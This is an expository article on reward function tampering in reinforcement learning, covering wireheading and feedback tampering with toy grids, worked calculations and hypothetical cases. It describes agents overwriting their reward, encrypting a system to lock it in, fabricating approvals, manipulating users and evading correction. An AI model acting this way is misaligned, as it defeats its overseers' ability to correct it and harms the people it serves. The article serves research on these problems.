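# Reward function tampering: wireheading and feedback tampering as one problem

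## The reward an agent is meant to get and the reward it receives

Reward function tampering is a failure that can occur when an AI system is built to maximise a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. A program, trained model or person produces that number, and a system that can change how it is produced may get more reward that way than by doing its job. This is called wireheading when the system rewrites the scoring code or overwrites the score itself, and feedback tampering when it influences the ratings or corrections from which a scoring model learns. Both depend on a difference between the reward the designers intended and the reward the system receives, which the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning does not represent.

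### Reinforcement learning in a small world

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. At each step, the agent observes the *state* of its surroundings and picks an *action*. The surroundings then move to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Many tasks are divided into *episodes*, such as one game of chess or one trip through a maze, after which everything resets. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the assumption behind the method the "reward hypothesis". It holds that whatever we mean by a goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of this one number.

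The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s)$, which assigns a number to each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. Solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode.

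Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a toy example that fits on a postcard. An agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds, some of them into a marked goal area. The reward at time $t$ is

$$R_t = \text{diamonds in the goal area} - \text{rocks in the goal area}.$$

Since the reward depends on the state, the agent receives it at every step. In a ten-step episode, an agent that gets one diamond into the goal area at step 4 and leaves it there collects 1 at each step from 4 to 10, for a total of 7. If it also pushes a rock in at step 7, the rock cancels out the diamond from then on and the total drops to 3. The best policy fetches diamonds quickly and keeps rocks out, which is what the designer wanted.

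The same vocabulary applies to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the model itself. An episode may be a single answer or a long session of tool use. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the training of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The algorithm samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and subtracts the group's average score. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The model "receives" reward in the sense that the score changes its weights, even if it never sees the score.

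### Intended, implemented and observed reward

In the grid, the symbol $R$ has described both the task and the signal that trains the agent. Everitt and Hutter, in a later version of their paper written with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, separate the two by adding one variable, the reward parameter $\Theta$, which determines which reward function is in force.

The *intended reward function* is the one that would reward the task the user wants done; its parameter is $\Theta_*$. The *implemented reward function* is the program, trained model or person that in fact turns information about the world into a number; its parameter at time $t$ is $\Theta_t$. The *observed reward* is the number that comes out of the implemented function and reaches the agent:

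$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad \text{(observed)}, \qquad R^*_t = R(S_t; \Theta_*) \quad \text{(intended)}.$$

In the grid, $\Theta$ can be a pair of weights, one for diamonds and one for rocks. The intended pair is $(+1, -1)$, but suppose a programmer types the weights in the wrong order. A goal area with one diamond then yields an observed reward of −1 instead of the intended +1, and each rock adds 1 to the observed reward. A better learning algorithm makes the outcome worse because it gets better at collecting rocks.

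Both formulas take the same state $S_t$, so any difference between the two rewards comes from the parameter. A reward function can also go wrong because it receives inaccurate information about the world, but that is a separate problem. Only $\Theta_t$ has a time index, because the implemented function can change during a run while the task stays fixed. A user who notices the swapped weights may correct them. The agent may also be able to change them, as it can in a second version of the grid that Everitt and Hutter built.

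The intended reward function is a standard that nobody can run, and every attempt to write it down or train it produces another implemented function. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses one grader to supply the training reward for language models and a stronger "golden" grader to score the trained model's answers to held-out prompts. The paper describes an oracle as unattainable and warns that agreement with the golden grader does not establish correctness. A reported gap between observed and intended reward is therefore usually a gap between two implemented functions, one of which the experimenter trusts more. The toy worlds are an exception because their designer can stipulate the task.

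### What the textbook model leaves out

Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as external to the agent, even when it happens inside the robot's or animal's own body. They reason that the reward defines the agent's task and so must be "beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This convention is sensible, because a learner that could redefine its task at will would hardly have a task. It also fits many cases well, such as a chess simulator in which the agent can only make legal moves and so cannot tamper with the scoring. But the convention does not prevent a real machine from interfering with how its reward is computed.

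Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, use the term "secure feedback assumption" for the assumption that the reward the agent observes always equals the true reward. They trace part of the confusion to the two uses of reward in an MDP, which are to evaluate how well a policy does the task and to give the agent feedback to learn from. In a simulator, one number can serve both purposes. Outside the simulator, the agent cannot change the standard by which the task is evaluated, but its feedback comes from a process in the same physical world as the agent. To illustrate this, Kumar and colleagues built a simulated world with no protected reward channel. In one version, they stored the reward as the distance between two blocks that the agent could push.

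An MDP can represent tampering if its state includes the code running on the scoring computer as well as the locations of the diamonds. But a state in which altered code produces a huge reward is then just a high-reward state, and the optimal policy is to reach it. Everitt and Hutter conclude that a standard MDP isn't enough to determine whether tampering has occurred. That requires information from outside the MDP about which part of the world counts as the reward function and what the user was relying on.

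### Where a real reward function sits

The reward can come from a program or test suite. For mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 developers used a checker that tidies up the model's answer, compares it with a reference answer using the algebra library SymPy, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, they ran the model's code against test cases and tried both the fraction of tests passed and an all-or-nothing score. They ran these tests on AWS Lambda, an Amazon cloud service, partly to keep grading from delaying training and partly because some tests needed more memory than the local machines had.

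Anyone who can edit the checker, the test files or the cloud account can change such a reward function. In practice that means the developers and sometimes language models, which wrote the test cases for several of the Olmo 3 datasets before the developers filtered them. Tests must also run a program to grade it, so the agent's own output runs in the same place that computes its reward. How much this matters depends on how well the developers have isolated the program from the tests.

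Even a test suite that no one has tampered with is an imperfect measure of the intended reward, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong on inputs that no test covers. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) addresses this problem by replacing tests with a program verifier, software that decides whether code meets a formal specification on all inputs, and using the verifier's diagnostics as the reward. On the benchmark DafnyBench, the share of held-out code-generation tasks that passed verification rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. This approach narrows the gap between the intended reward and the received reward a good deal, provided the specification is correct.

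**A reward model trained on human preferences.** Many tasks have no checker. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, and it is unclear how anyone would write that down as a formula. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network $\hat r$ then learned to assign rewards that would explain the choices. If the rewards in clip 1 add up to $A$ and those in clip 2 to $B$, the model takes the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to be

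$$\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A} + e^{B}}.$$

With totals of 2 and 1, that is about 73%. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make such predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. People compared clips covering less than 1% of the agent's experience, and some of the new behaviours took only about an hour of their time.

A reward model is a file of weights on the developers' machines, and anyone who can write to the file can change it. A contractor without access to the file can also change the reward function slightly by choosing between two clips, because the weights are learned from those comparisons.

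**A person or a language model as judge.** A person can also give the reward directly. Christiano and colleagues considered this too expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and developers now tend to use a language model instead. The Olmo 3 developers hosted Qwen3 32B themselves and prompted it to score chat answers between 0 and 1, sometimes with a reference answer. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Kim, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) ran the judge and the model in training on separate nodes of a computing cluster and sent the verdicts from one to the other. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a judge that was given only the trained model's answer, not its reasoning, and ran on fixed hardware and software to limit variation in its verdicts.

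When a model grades the agent, the reward function includes the model's prompt as well as its weights, so anyone who writes the grading instructions or chooses the grading model can change it. Running the judge on a separate machine makes its files harder for the agent to reach, but the agent can still influence the judge through its output, which the judge has to read. A human judge has no files to lock, and anything the person reads, hears or grows tired of can alter the scores. The agent may cause some of these changes.

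### Updating the function while the agent acts

Developers can train a reward model once, freeze it, and then train the agent against it. But the people giving feedback have then seen only early behaviour. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that their comparisons didn't cover, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. Christiano and colleagues found that an agent trained this way on the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

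Their remedy was *online reward modelling*, in which the reward function keeps changing while the agent acts. Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts and adjusts its policy to raise the reward that the current reward model predicts. People compare new clips of the agent's behaviour. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, and its new weights go back to the agent.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, apply the same loop to tasks that are hard to check, including writing short stories. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, against a reward model built from the same model, and used the stronger Claude Opus 4.1 in place of a human expert. With a fixed reward model, the expert's scores for the stories rose at first, then fell within a few hundred training steps. At its best point, this run achieved 8%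 of the gain available from training directly on the expert's scores. When Ye and Benton collected new written critiques at intervals and retrained the reward model on them, they recovered around 80% of that gain, with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements than direct training needed. Reward models trained on the expert's scores without critiques held up much less well.

There are good practical reasons to update the reward function during training, and the evidence that it helps is fairly strong, but doing so changes what the agent's actions can affect. With a frozen reward model, $\Theta_t$ is the same at every step, and nothing the agent does to its raters can alter it. With online reward modelling, each round of feedback on the agent's recent behaviour produces a new $\Theta_{t+1}$. The agent therefore helps to determine which reward function it will face next, without having to break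 into a system or edit a file. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes the human's feedback as a target of optimisation once an agent maximises a reward function while still learning it.

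## Wireheading: changing the reward code or its output

*Wireheading* here means an agent rewriting its reward code or overwriting its score. The term comes from experiments on rats, by way of science fiction, and has since acquired several meanings.

### From a rat's brain to a reward program

In 1953, at McGill University, the psychologist James Olds put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open space and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second shocks. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024), he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last shock. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, treated the current as a reward in the technical sense, meaning that the animal repeats whatever brings it on.

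*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes the famous version of the experiment, in which rats stepped on a pedal to send current through two silver wires in their own brains for at most half a second. The pedal delivered nothing else. Rats pressed it 200 times an hour or more, and often about 5,000 times if the wires ended in the posterior hypothalamus, deep in the brain. When the current was off, they soon settled to about five presses an hour or fewer. To reach a pedal, rats would cross a grid that shocked their feet, and they tolerated more pain than rats that hadn't eaten for a day would tolerate for food.

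The results in Olds are more mixed than the retellings, which tend to add that the rats forgot to eat and sleep, as Everitt and Hutter do. One rat pressed the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started pressing again. Another, with its electrode in the septal area, pressed 1,000 times an hour in daily one-hour sessions, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours. Of 76 electrode positions in an early sample, 36 made rats seek the current, 11 made them avoid it, and the rest did neither.

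Other researchers later found rats that chose the current over food until they starved. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* describes rats that received such stimulation continuously for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first, stabilised within one to three weeks, and then gained weight with the current still on. The paper presents this as refuting the idea that the current overrides the need to eat. That seems too strong, because the experimenters delivered the current and the rats never had to choose between a pedal and a meal. But the result does suggest that the earlier rats starved because they had to choose, not because the current had switched off their hunger.

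In Larry Niven's 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*, people take the place of the rats. His "wireheads" have an implant that sends current to the brain's pleasure centre, and they usually die because they neglect everything else.

Researchers later applied the word to machines, but the problem turned up in a machine design unrelated to Niven. Everitt and Hutter suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that defines what it is trying to maximise. It makes a change only after proving that the change yields more expected utility, measured by its existing utility function, than leaving the code as it is, so it can't simply swap in an easier goal.

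The reward, however, is a string of bits in the machine's memory. In one worked example, the total reward rises by 3 whenever bits 17 and 18 both read 1, and Schmidhuber assumes that only inputs from outside can change those bits. Without this assumption, the machine could prove that it should repeatedly write the two 1s itself, and this plan would pass the test of the old utility function, which counts whatever the bits contain.

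*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that even a reward as abstract as the score in a board game has to be computed by a sensor or a set of transistors. An agent that can act broadly enough could tamper with that hardware and give itself a high reward "by fiat". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had already written about wireheading in machines. According to *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018), Yampolskiy regarded drug addiction as the human form of wireheading and concluded that wireheading was a real and open problem for rational, self-improving machines.

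### The code, the parameters and the number

In the narrow sense, wireheading covers only changes to the reward function's code or its output. Everitt and Hutter represent every change to the function with the parameter $\Theta_t$. On a real machine, however, the program, its stored settings and the number it produces are usually in different places, so an agent might reach one without the others.

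One way an agent could wirehead is by changing the program that computes its reward. Some versions of Super Mario World contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves inside the game. Everitt and Hutter call their example "half-real" because the bug exists but the agent that uses it to set its own score is imaginary. The bug can be triggered with button presses alone, so a game console that accepts no other input is less safe than a chess simulator, even though the two look equally safe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a hypothetical agent that finds a buffer overflow in its reward function, a flaw that lets oversized data spill into neighbouring memory. For the agent, the paper notes, this is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works".

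The parameters are the numbers that the program looks up when it runs. In the second version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, Everitt and Hutter put the two weights on the floor as tiles, and the agent flips a weight between −1 and +1 by standing on its tile. The reward is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

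The user sets the weights to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, so one diamond and two rocks in the goal area give 1 − 2 = −1. If the agent visits the rock tile, the rock weight flips to +1 and the same objects give 1 + 2 = 3. The agent therefore gets the most reward by flipping the weight and pushing every diamond and rock into the goal area. The formula hasn't changed, so someone who checked only the code would find it intact. With a learned reward model, the equivalent is writing to the file of weights.

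An agent can also leave both alone and change the number after the function has computed it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists the machine register that holds the reward as a separate target from the code that implements the reward model. A thought experiment in the 2019 version of Everitt and Hutter's paper illustrates this kind of tampering. An automated system administrator monitors a computer network's memory and storage, blocks attacks and installs patches. Its designers wrote its reward function carefully and trained it thoroughly. While examining a suspicious process, it finds a variable in memory that correlates almost perfectly with its reward, and discovers that changing this variable raises the reward far beyond the normal range. It then starts to encrypt the whole system with a secret key so that nothing can bring the number down again.

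The encryption matters because the reward program runs again at the next step and writes a fresh value, so an overwritten number lasts only until then unless the agent keeps overwriting it or locks everything else out. A flipped parameter keeps producing high reward until someone flips it back. A better reward function would not have helped the network's owners, since theirs was working correctly the whole time.

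### What else people call wireheading

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, use the word more widely. For them an agent wireheads when it corrupts its own internal structure to get maximal reward without achieving the designer's goal, and they find six places where it could do so. Applied to a cleaning robot, the list looks like this:

| What the agent changes | What a cleaning robot might do | In the narrower terms |
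|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Write the highest possible value where its reward is stored | Wireheading |
| Reward function | Install a function that gives every room top marks | Wireheading |
| Observation | Feed itself a picture of a clean room | Input tampering |
| Observation function | Alter its camera software so that every room looks clean | Input tampering |
| Belief | Edit its memory to record that the room is clean | Input tampering |
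| Belief update | Rewrite its reasoning so that any evidence points to a clean room | Input tampering |

Whether the robot gains from the last four depends on the reward function's input. If the reward is computed directly from the actual state of the room, a false picture doesn't increase it. If it is computed from the camera image, the robot can get more reward by blocking its view. Designers can prevent this by rewarding the robot for what it believes about the room, since it will still remember dirt it can no longer see. But then the robot can get more reward by editing its memory.

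Majha and colleagues demonstrated the first four in a simulated grid. They built on *AIXIjs* (2017), a browser demo in which stepping on a special tile replaces every later reward with the largest safe integer in JavaScript, roughly 10<sup>16</sup>. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the tile, while those with less computing power sometimes missed it. This is more an illustration than a discovery, because the experimenters supplied the tile and *AIXIjs* itself calls wireheading "almost by definition" the rational choice for an agent that maximises reward.

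Majha and colleagues formally define wireheading by comparing the agent with one whose actions can affect only the outside world, and they treat a departure from that agent's behaviour as wireheading. They acknowledge that this definition is too broad. For example, an agent that corrected the programmer's swapped weights for rocks and diamonds would count as wireheading. The setup also has no human who corrects the reward function while the agent runs, so the list doesn't include influencing that person's feedback.

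Some writers apply the term more broadly, to any reward an agent makes for itself. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents could fill their own satiation signal, which rewarded them for relieving their needs. They ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, although solving it was optimal at every setting the experimenters checked. Capping the total return from the signal did not prevent this, but a modest penalty for resetting it did. The paper calls this wireheading, but it isn't in the narrow sense, because the agents collected a reward that was already part of the function, and nothing changed the function or its output.

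Another broad use of "wireheading" covers any corruption of the signals that reach the agent. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, notes that people sometimes use the word for self-delusion, as when an agent routes its observations through a "delusion box" that alters them. The robot with its eyes closed wireheads in this sense, even though its reward function and that function's output are intact. Everitt and Hutter's usage has changed. Their earlier paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), called self-delusion "direct" wireheading, to distinguish it from shifting the evidence about which utility function is correct.

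Wireheading can also mean pleasure without achievement, which is Niven's sense. A person on a euphoric drug fits this sense but has no reward program to edit. The system administrator overwrites its reward, but nothing in the story requires it to feel anything. *clarifying wireheading terminology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, groups drugs that mimic dopamine with setting the reward register. It also defines wireheading more narrowly than Everitt and Hutter do, limiting the term to changes in the reward value itself and treating a changed reward function as a separate problem.

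*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses two of these meanings on a single page. It defines wireheading as manipulating the apparatus that measures reward, but also describes it as occurring when agents raise their reward without a matching improvement at the task. The second description would include every exploit of a badly written reward function. Readers can therefore learn little from a report that a system "wireheaded" unless they know what the system changed.

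### How far the comparison with brains holds

The comparison is right about the central substitution. Olds thought the current excited cells that normally respond to food and sex, so the wire supplied the signal without the food or sex. The behavior was also more than a reflex, since rats learned a maze to reach the pedal, and over four days their average time on the first run fell from more than 100 seconds to 12.

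The comparison with rats is less helpful about pleasure. In the 1980s most psychologists believed that the brain chemical dopamine carried the pleasure of a reward. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* recounts how experiments on rats overturned this belief and separated "wanting" a reward from "liking" it. A rat that presses a pedal 5,000 times an hour plainly wants the current, but the pressing doesn't show how much the rat enjoys it. In reinforcement learning, an agent can receive reward without wanting or liking it.

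In the rat experiments, researchers implanted the wires and built the pedal, so a rat had only to step on it once to discover the shortcut. Most machines would have to find a way to tamper with their reward on their own. The experiments therefore show what happens after an animal discovers a shortcut, but they provide little evidence about how likely a machine is to discover one.

The picture of the addict who wastes away is probably the most misleading part of the analogy. Wireheads in fiction are mainly a danger to themselves, but an agent that counts future reward has a reason to keep the power on and to keep people from restoring the old function. The system administrator's encryption is a small example of this. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), citing Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, warns that stable wireheading "could plausibly require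 asserting control over all existing infrastructure".

Schmidhuber describes a case closer to the addict. If the best policy is to repeat one "pleasure center-activating action" forever, a Gödel machine may delete most of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs. The two outcomes are compatible, because deleting that software makes sense only if nothing can interrupt the reward, and the reward of a program running on somebody else's server can be interrupted. How much such a program would gain by defending its reward depends on how far ahead it counts reward. For example, an agent whose episode ends in ten steps would gain nothing by securing electricity for next year.

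## Feedback tampering: influencing what trains the reward function

An agent that cannot access its reward code may still be able to influence the feedback or updates that train the reward function. This is *feedback tampering*. Online reward modelling and other methods that keep correcting the reward function while the agent acts create the opportunity for it.

### A repair that opens a second way in

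People who write reward functions by hand often have to correct them. Suppose designers want smooth traffic and reward simulated cars for their average speed. The cars may respond by blocking the on-ramps of a motorway. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate the correction. A person writes a first reward function and an agent trains on it. Someone then compares runs by this agent with runs by a reference policy, and the algorithm learns a correction $g$ to add to the original:

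$$\hat r_{\text{new}} = \hat r_{\text{written}} + g.$$

The algorithm keeps $g$ close to zero where the written function already ranked two runs the way the person did. Where the ranking was wrong, it favors lowering the score of the worse run, because most harmful reward functions give too much reward somewhere. The agent then retrains on the corrected function and the cycle repeats. On a set of benchmarks with flawed reward functions, this method matched or beat learning a reward function from scratch, with far fewer comparisons. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) similarly reports that agents persistently exploited errors in their reward model only when the experimenters had frozen the feedback.

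This is good evidence that updates repair bad reward functions, but much weaker evidence about how an agent might influence the updates. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated their preference labels from a formula, so an agent could not have changed the labels through flattery.

Feedback is harder to protect than a file of weights because it is supposed to depend on what the agent does. A rater who never saw the agent's behaviour could not correct it. Kumar and colleagues expect feedback that agents can influence to become the norm in important applications, particularly when people provide the feedback. Training only on data collected before the agent acts would remove most of the opportunity for tampering, but they expect real projects to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which would give agents that opportunity again.

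### From an action to a different reward function

In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and Hutter write out the steps by which an action can change the reward function. The feedback $D_t$ depends on the current state $S_t$ and on what the user wants, $\Theta_*$. The reward model, $RM$, converts all the feedback so far into the reward parameter in force at that step:

$$D_t \sim P(\,\cdot \mid S_t, \Theta_*), \qquad \Theta_t = RM(D_1, \dots, D_t).$$

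An action $A_1$ can therefore affect the reward through the chain

$$\text{action } A_1 \to \text{state } S_2 \to \text{feedback } D_2 \to \text{reward parameter } \Theta_2 \to \text{reward } R_2.$$

The user also corrects the agent through this chain. Suppose the reward model in the rocks-and-diamonds grid wrongly gives rocks a positive weight. The agent pushes a rock into the goal area, the user sees it and objects, that feedback lowers the weight, and the agent stops getting reward for rocks. Removing the chain would also remove the user's ability to correct the agent.

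The designers want the agent to use a shorter chain, $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, in which the agent changes the world and gets rewarded for the change. A standard agent adds up its reward regardless of which chain produced it.

The state $S_t$ includes the user as well as the rocks. The agent can change the state by putting the user in a good mood or telling the user something false, which can alter the feedback without changing $\Theta_*$. Everitt and Hutter call the reward model in this set-up "naive" because it makes the same update whether a signal came from a careful judge or an equipment accident.

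### Four routes

In each example from the two versions of the paper, the agent blocks the feedback, fabricates it, chooses its source, or changes the person who gives it.

An agent can block feedback simply by avoiding the user. In the 2021 version of the grid with weights on floor tiles, the agent starts with a reward function that wrongly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If it steps on the user's tile, the user corrects both weights. The map holds two rocks and one diamond. If the agent doesn't use the weight tiles, it can collect 2 per step by avoiding the user and getting both rocks into the goal area, but only 1 per step, from the diamond, if it accepts the correction. Everitt and Hutter also imagine an expert and a fool who chase the agent to give it feedback. The agent runs from both if it plans by its current reward function and expects its later actions to follow whatever reward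 function it has at that point.

Feedback can also arrive but have no effect. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an assistant that persuades its user to distrust the sources most likely to criticise it.

An AI can fabricate feedback without involving a user. In one of Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical cases, a city called AItopia puts an AI in charge of its water, electricity, traffic and public funding. Residents submit their preferences through a web interface. While trying to improve the interface, the AI discovers that it can submit as many preferences as it likes. It is soon approving all its own actions, including the act of submitting these approvals. Residents can still vote, but their votes make up a shrinking share of the data. In a simpler example, a user trains a robot by pressing a button on its head, and the robot finds that it can press the button itself by banging its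 head against a wall.

*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) defines feedback tampering as influencing the users who train a learned reward model. This definition is too narrow to cover the city's AI or the robot, since neither influences a user. It also leaves out an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update to replace its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. This last case is close to wireheading because the agent's reward function ends up rewritten, but the agent does this through the channel for legitimate updates.

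An agent can also get honest feedback from the wrong person. Everitt and Hutter put an expert and a fool in the grid. The expert reports what the user wants, and the fool approves of anything. If the user wants neither rocks nor diamonds, the agent can earn no reward after visiting the expert, but it gets a reward of 1 for every object after visiting the fool.

In the last group of cases, the agent changes the person giving feedback. A hypothetical robot that finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds asks its user a "suggestive question". Claiming infinite wisdom, it assures the user that people who ask for rocks will live in luxury in the afterlife. The user says "rocks", and the reward model counts the answer as evidence of what the user wants. Other hypothetical agents plant false memories of good deeds not yet rewarded, or give their users a drug that makes them approve of everything.

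The only case in this group that Everitt and Hutter label "possibly real" is a social network that gradually erodes a user's intellectual integrity until the user likes what the network serves. By then the user's "likes" are sincere, so comparing them with the user's current opinions would reveal no problem. Kumar and colleagues imagine an assistant that gets its user hooked on games, because a person who wants to play games is easier to predict and satisfy. They judge the assistant by the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation, so the change in the user's opinions doesn't hide the problem.

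Feedback tampering is an obvious concern with language models. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes language as a convincing medium for manipulating human judgement, and suggests that different people could talk to the agent and evaluate it. This would help against suggestive questions, but the evaluator would still have to read what the agent wrote and could be influenced by it.

Some would not call the suggestive question tampering. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reserves the word for deeper and more lasting changes to users, such as to their values, and uses "feedback gaming" for behaviour that only gets a better rating from them. The narrower usage makes sense when the rating is itself the reward and is discarded after use. With a learned reward model, a single misleading answer stays in the training data and affects later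 rewards, even if the user soon forgets the conversation.

### The expert and the fool in numbers

In an appendix to the 2019 version, Everitt and Hutter reduce the expert-and-fool example to something small enough to calculate by hand. At each step, the agent chooses whether to ask the expert, ask the fool, pick up a rock or look for a diamond, and it no longer moves around a grid. There are three states, with two actions between them, and the probabilities are as follows.

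| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The user wants rocks | 0.5 |
| The user wants diamonds | 0.5 |
| The episode starts with the expert | 1 |
| The expert names what the user wants | 1 |
| The fool says "rock" | 1 |
| An attempt to reach the expert or the fool, or to get a rock, succeeds | 1 |
| A search for a diamond succeeds | 0.25 |
| A search for a diamond finds nothing | 0.75 |
| Feedback arrives while the agent is gathering | 0 |

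The fool in this version always answers "rock", which is simpler than approving of everything. The reward in a state is 1 if the agent has just gathered the thing that the *latest* feedback named, and 0 otherwise. Asking for feedback therefore uses a step and gives no reward in itself.

Suppose the user wants diamonds. The expert says so in the first state, where the reward is 0. If the agent then looks for diamonds twice, no new feedback arrives, so "diamond" stays in force and each search has a one-in-four chance of paying:

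$$0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.$$

Alternatively, the agent can ask the fool and then pick up a rock. The visit to the fool pays nothing, but "rock" is now the latest feedback, and the agent is certain to get a rock:

$$0 + 0 + 1 = 1.$$

A standard agent maximises observed reward, so its best plan is to ask the fool, which gets the user 0. If the agent looked for diamonds instead, it and the user would each get 0.5. Everitt and Hutter also describe redesigned agents that value asking the fool at 0.

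When the agent goes to the fool, it already knows what the user wants because the expert has just told it, so more information from the expert would not help. The fool gives the agent a different standard that is easier to meet.

If the user wants rocks, the agent picks up two rocks, collects a reward of 2 and has no reason to visit the fool. The same agent therefore behaves perfectly in half of all episodes. A developer who tested it only with users who wanted rocks would not see the tampering.

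The same calculation extends to an episode with $m$ states, where the agent has $m - 1$ actions. Looking for diamonds every time is worth $0.25(m-1)$. Asking the fool takes one action and each remaining action yields a rock, so that plan is worth $m - 2$ in observed reward.

| States in the episode | Looking for diamonds: observed reward and value to the user | Asking the fool, then gathering rocks: observed reward | Asking the fool, then gathering rocks: value to the user |
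|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 2.5 | 9 | 0 |
| 101 | 25 | 99 | 0 |

With two states, the agent has no time to benefit from the fool's answer, so it does its job. With three or more, tampering earns $0.75m - 1.75$ more than doing the job, because it uses up only one step however long the episode lasts, and each later step brings in an extra 0.75 on average. A short trial could therefore show an agent behaving well even though the same agent, given more time, would go straight to the fool.

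Making the agent better at finding diamonds helps less than one might hope. If a search succeeds with probability $p$, the honest plan is worth $p(m-1)$, and asking the fool pays whenever

$$p < \frac{m-2}{m-1}.$$

With three states, the agent must find a diamond half the time for the honest plan to match the fool plan. The required success rate rises to 90% with 11 states and 99% with 101. Any agent that sometimes fails does better with the fool plan once there are enough states.

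The example makes tampering unrealistically easy in one respect. A single word from the fool overrides everything the expert said, whereas the reward model that Christiano and colleagues trained fits all the comparisons collected so far, so one odd answer would barely change it. But tampering could still be worthwhile if it took more visits. If the agent had to visit the fool 30 times before "rock" took effect, tampering would become worthwhile at 42 states instead of three. A more serious limitation is that the expert speaks only once. Regular visits from the expert would cut the agent's gains short, and would also give it a reason to avoid the expert.

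### Tampering without deceit, and without any change

Nobody lies in this example. The expert tells the truth, the fool says "rock" to everyone, and the agent makes no claims and simply goes where the reward is higher. The robot that bangs its head doesn't even need to know what the button is for. If it hits the wall by accident and its reward goes up, ordinary reinforcement learning can make the behaviour more frequent. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrate in *Alignment Tampering* that a language model can skew its own reward model without deceiving a rater, because the raters are comparing answers that the model wrote.

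Accidental tampering is more likely when the task brings the agent into contact with the source of its feedback. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent that handles inanimate objects can avoid influencing its human supervisor more easily than one that has to talk to the supervisor. In their simulated world, they can measure how far the feedback the agent receives differs from the feedback the provider sent. But they say they have no principled way to tell whether an agent actively tampered or merely failed to preserve the conditions that the feedback needed. Random exploration and the ordinary physics of the world can also corrupt the signal. They recommend comparing both the corruption and the agent's task performance with those of a baseline agent.

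Bad feedback can also arise without any influence from the agent. In the Atari experiments, human raters could have encouraged the agents to explore, but their feedback instead created "reward pits" that trapped the agents in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. This is a flaw in the training of the reward function, and a user could reasonably blame the raters for it.

An agent that avoids a correction is harder to classify, because it leaves the reward function unchanged. Suppose two agents in the grid start with the same wrong weights. One steps on the user's tile, has its weights corrected, and then forges a message that restores the old ones. The other walks around the user and is never corrected. Both end up with the same reward function and push the same rocks into the goal area, so they serve the user equally badly. A test that looked only for changes to the reward function would flag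 the first agent but not the second.

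## The definition that covers both

Both agents tamper under the definition that Everitt and Hutter adopted in the 2021 version of their paper. The definition depends on what the user was relying on, so an agent can tamper with its reward function by rewriting it or by keeping it from changing.

### What the user takes for granted

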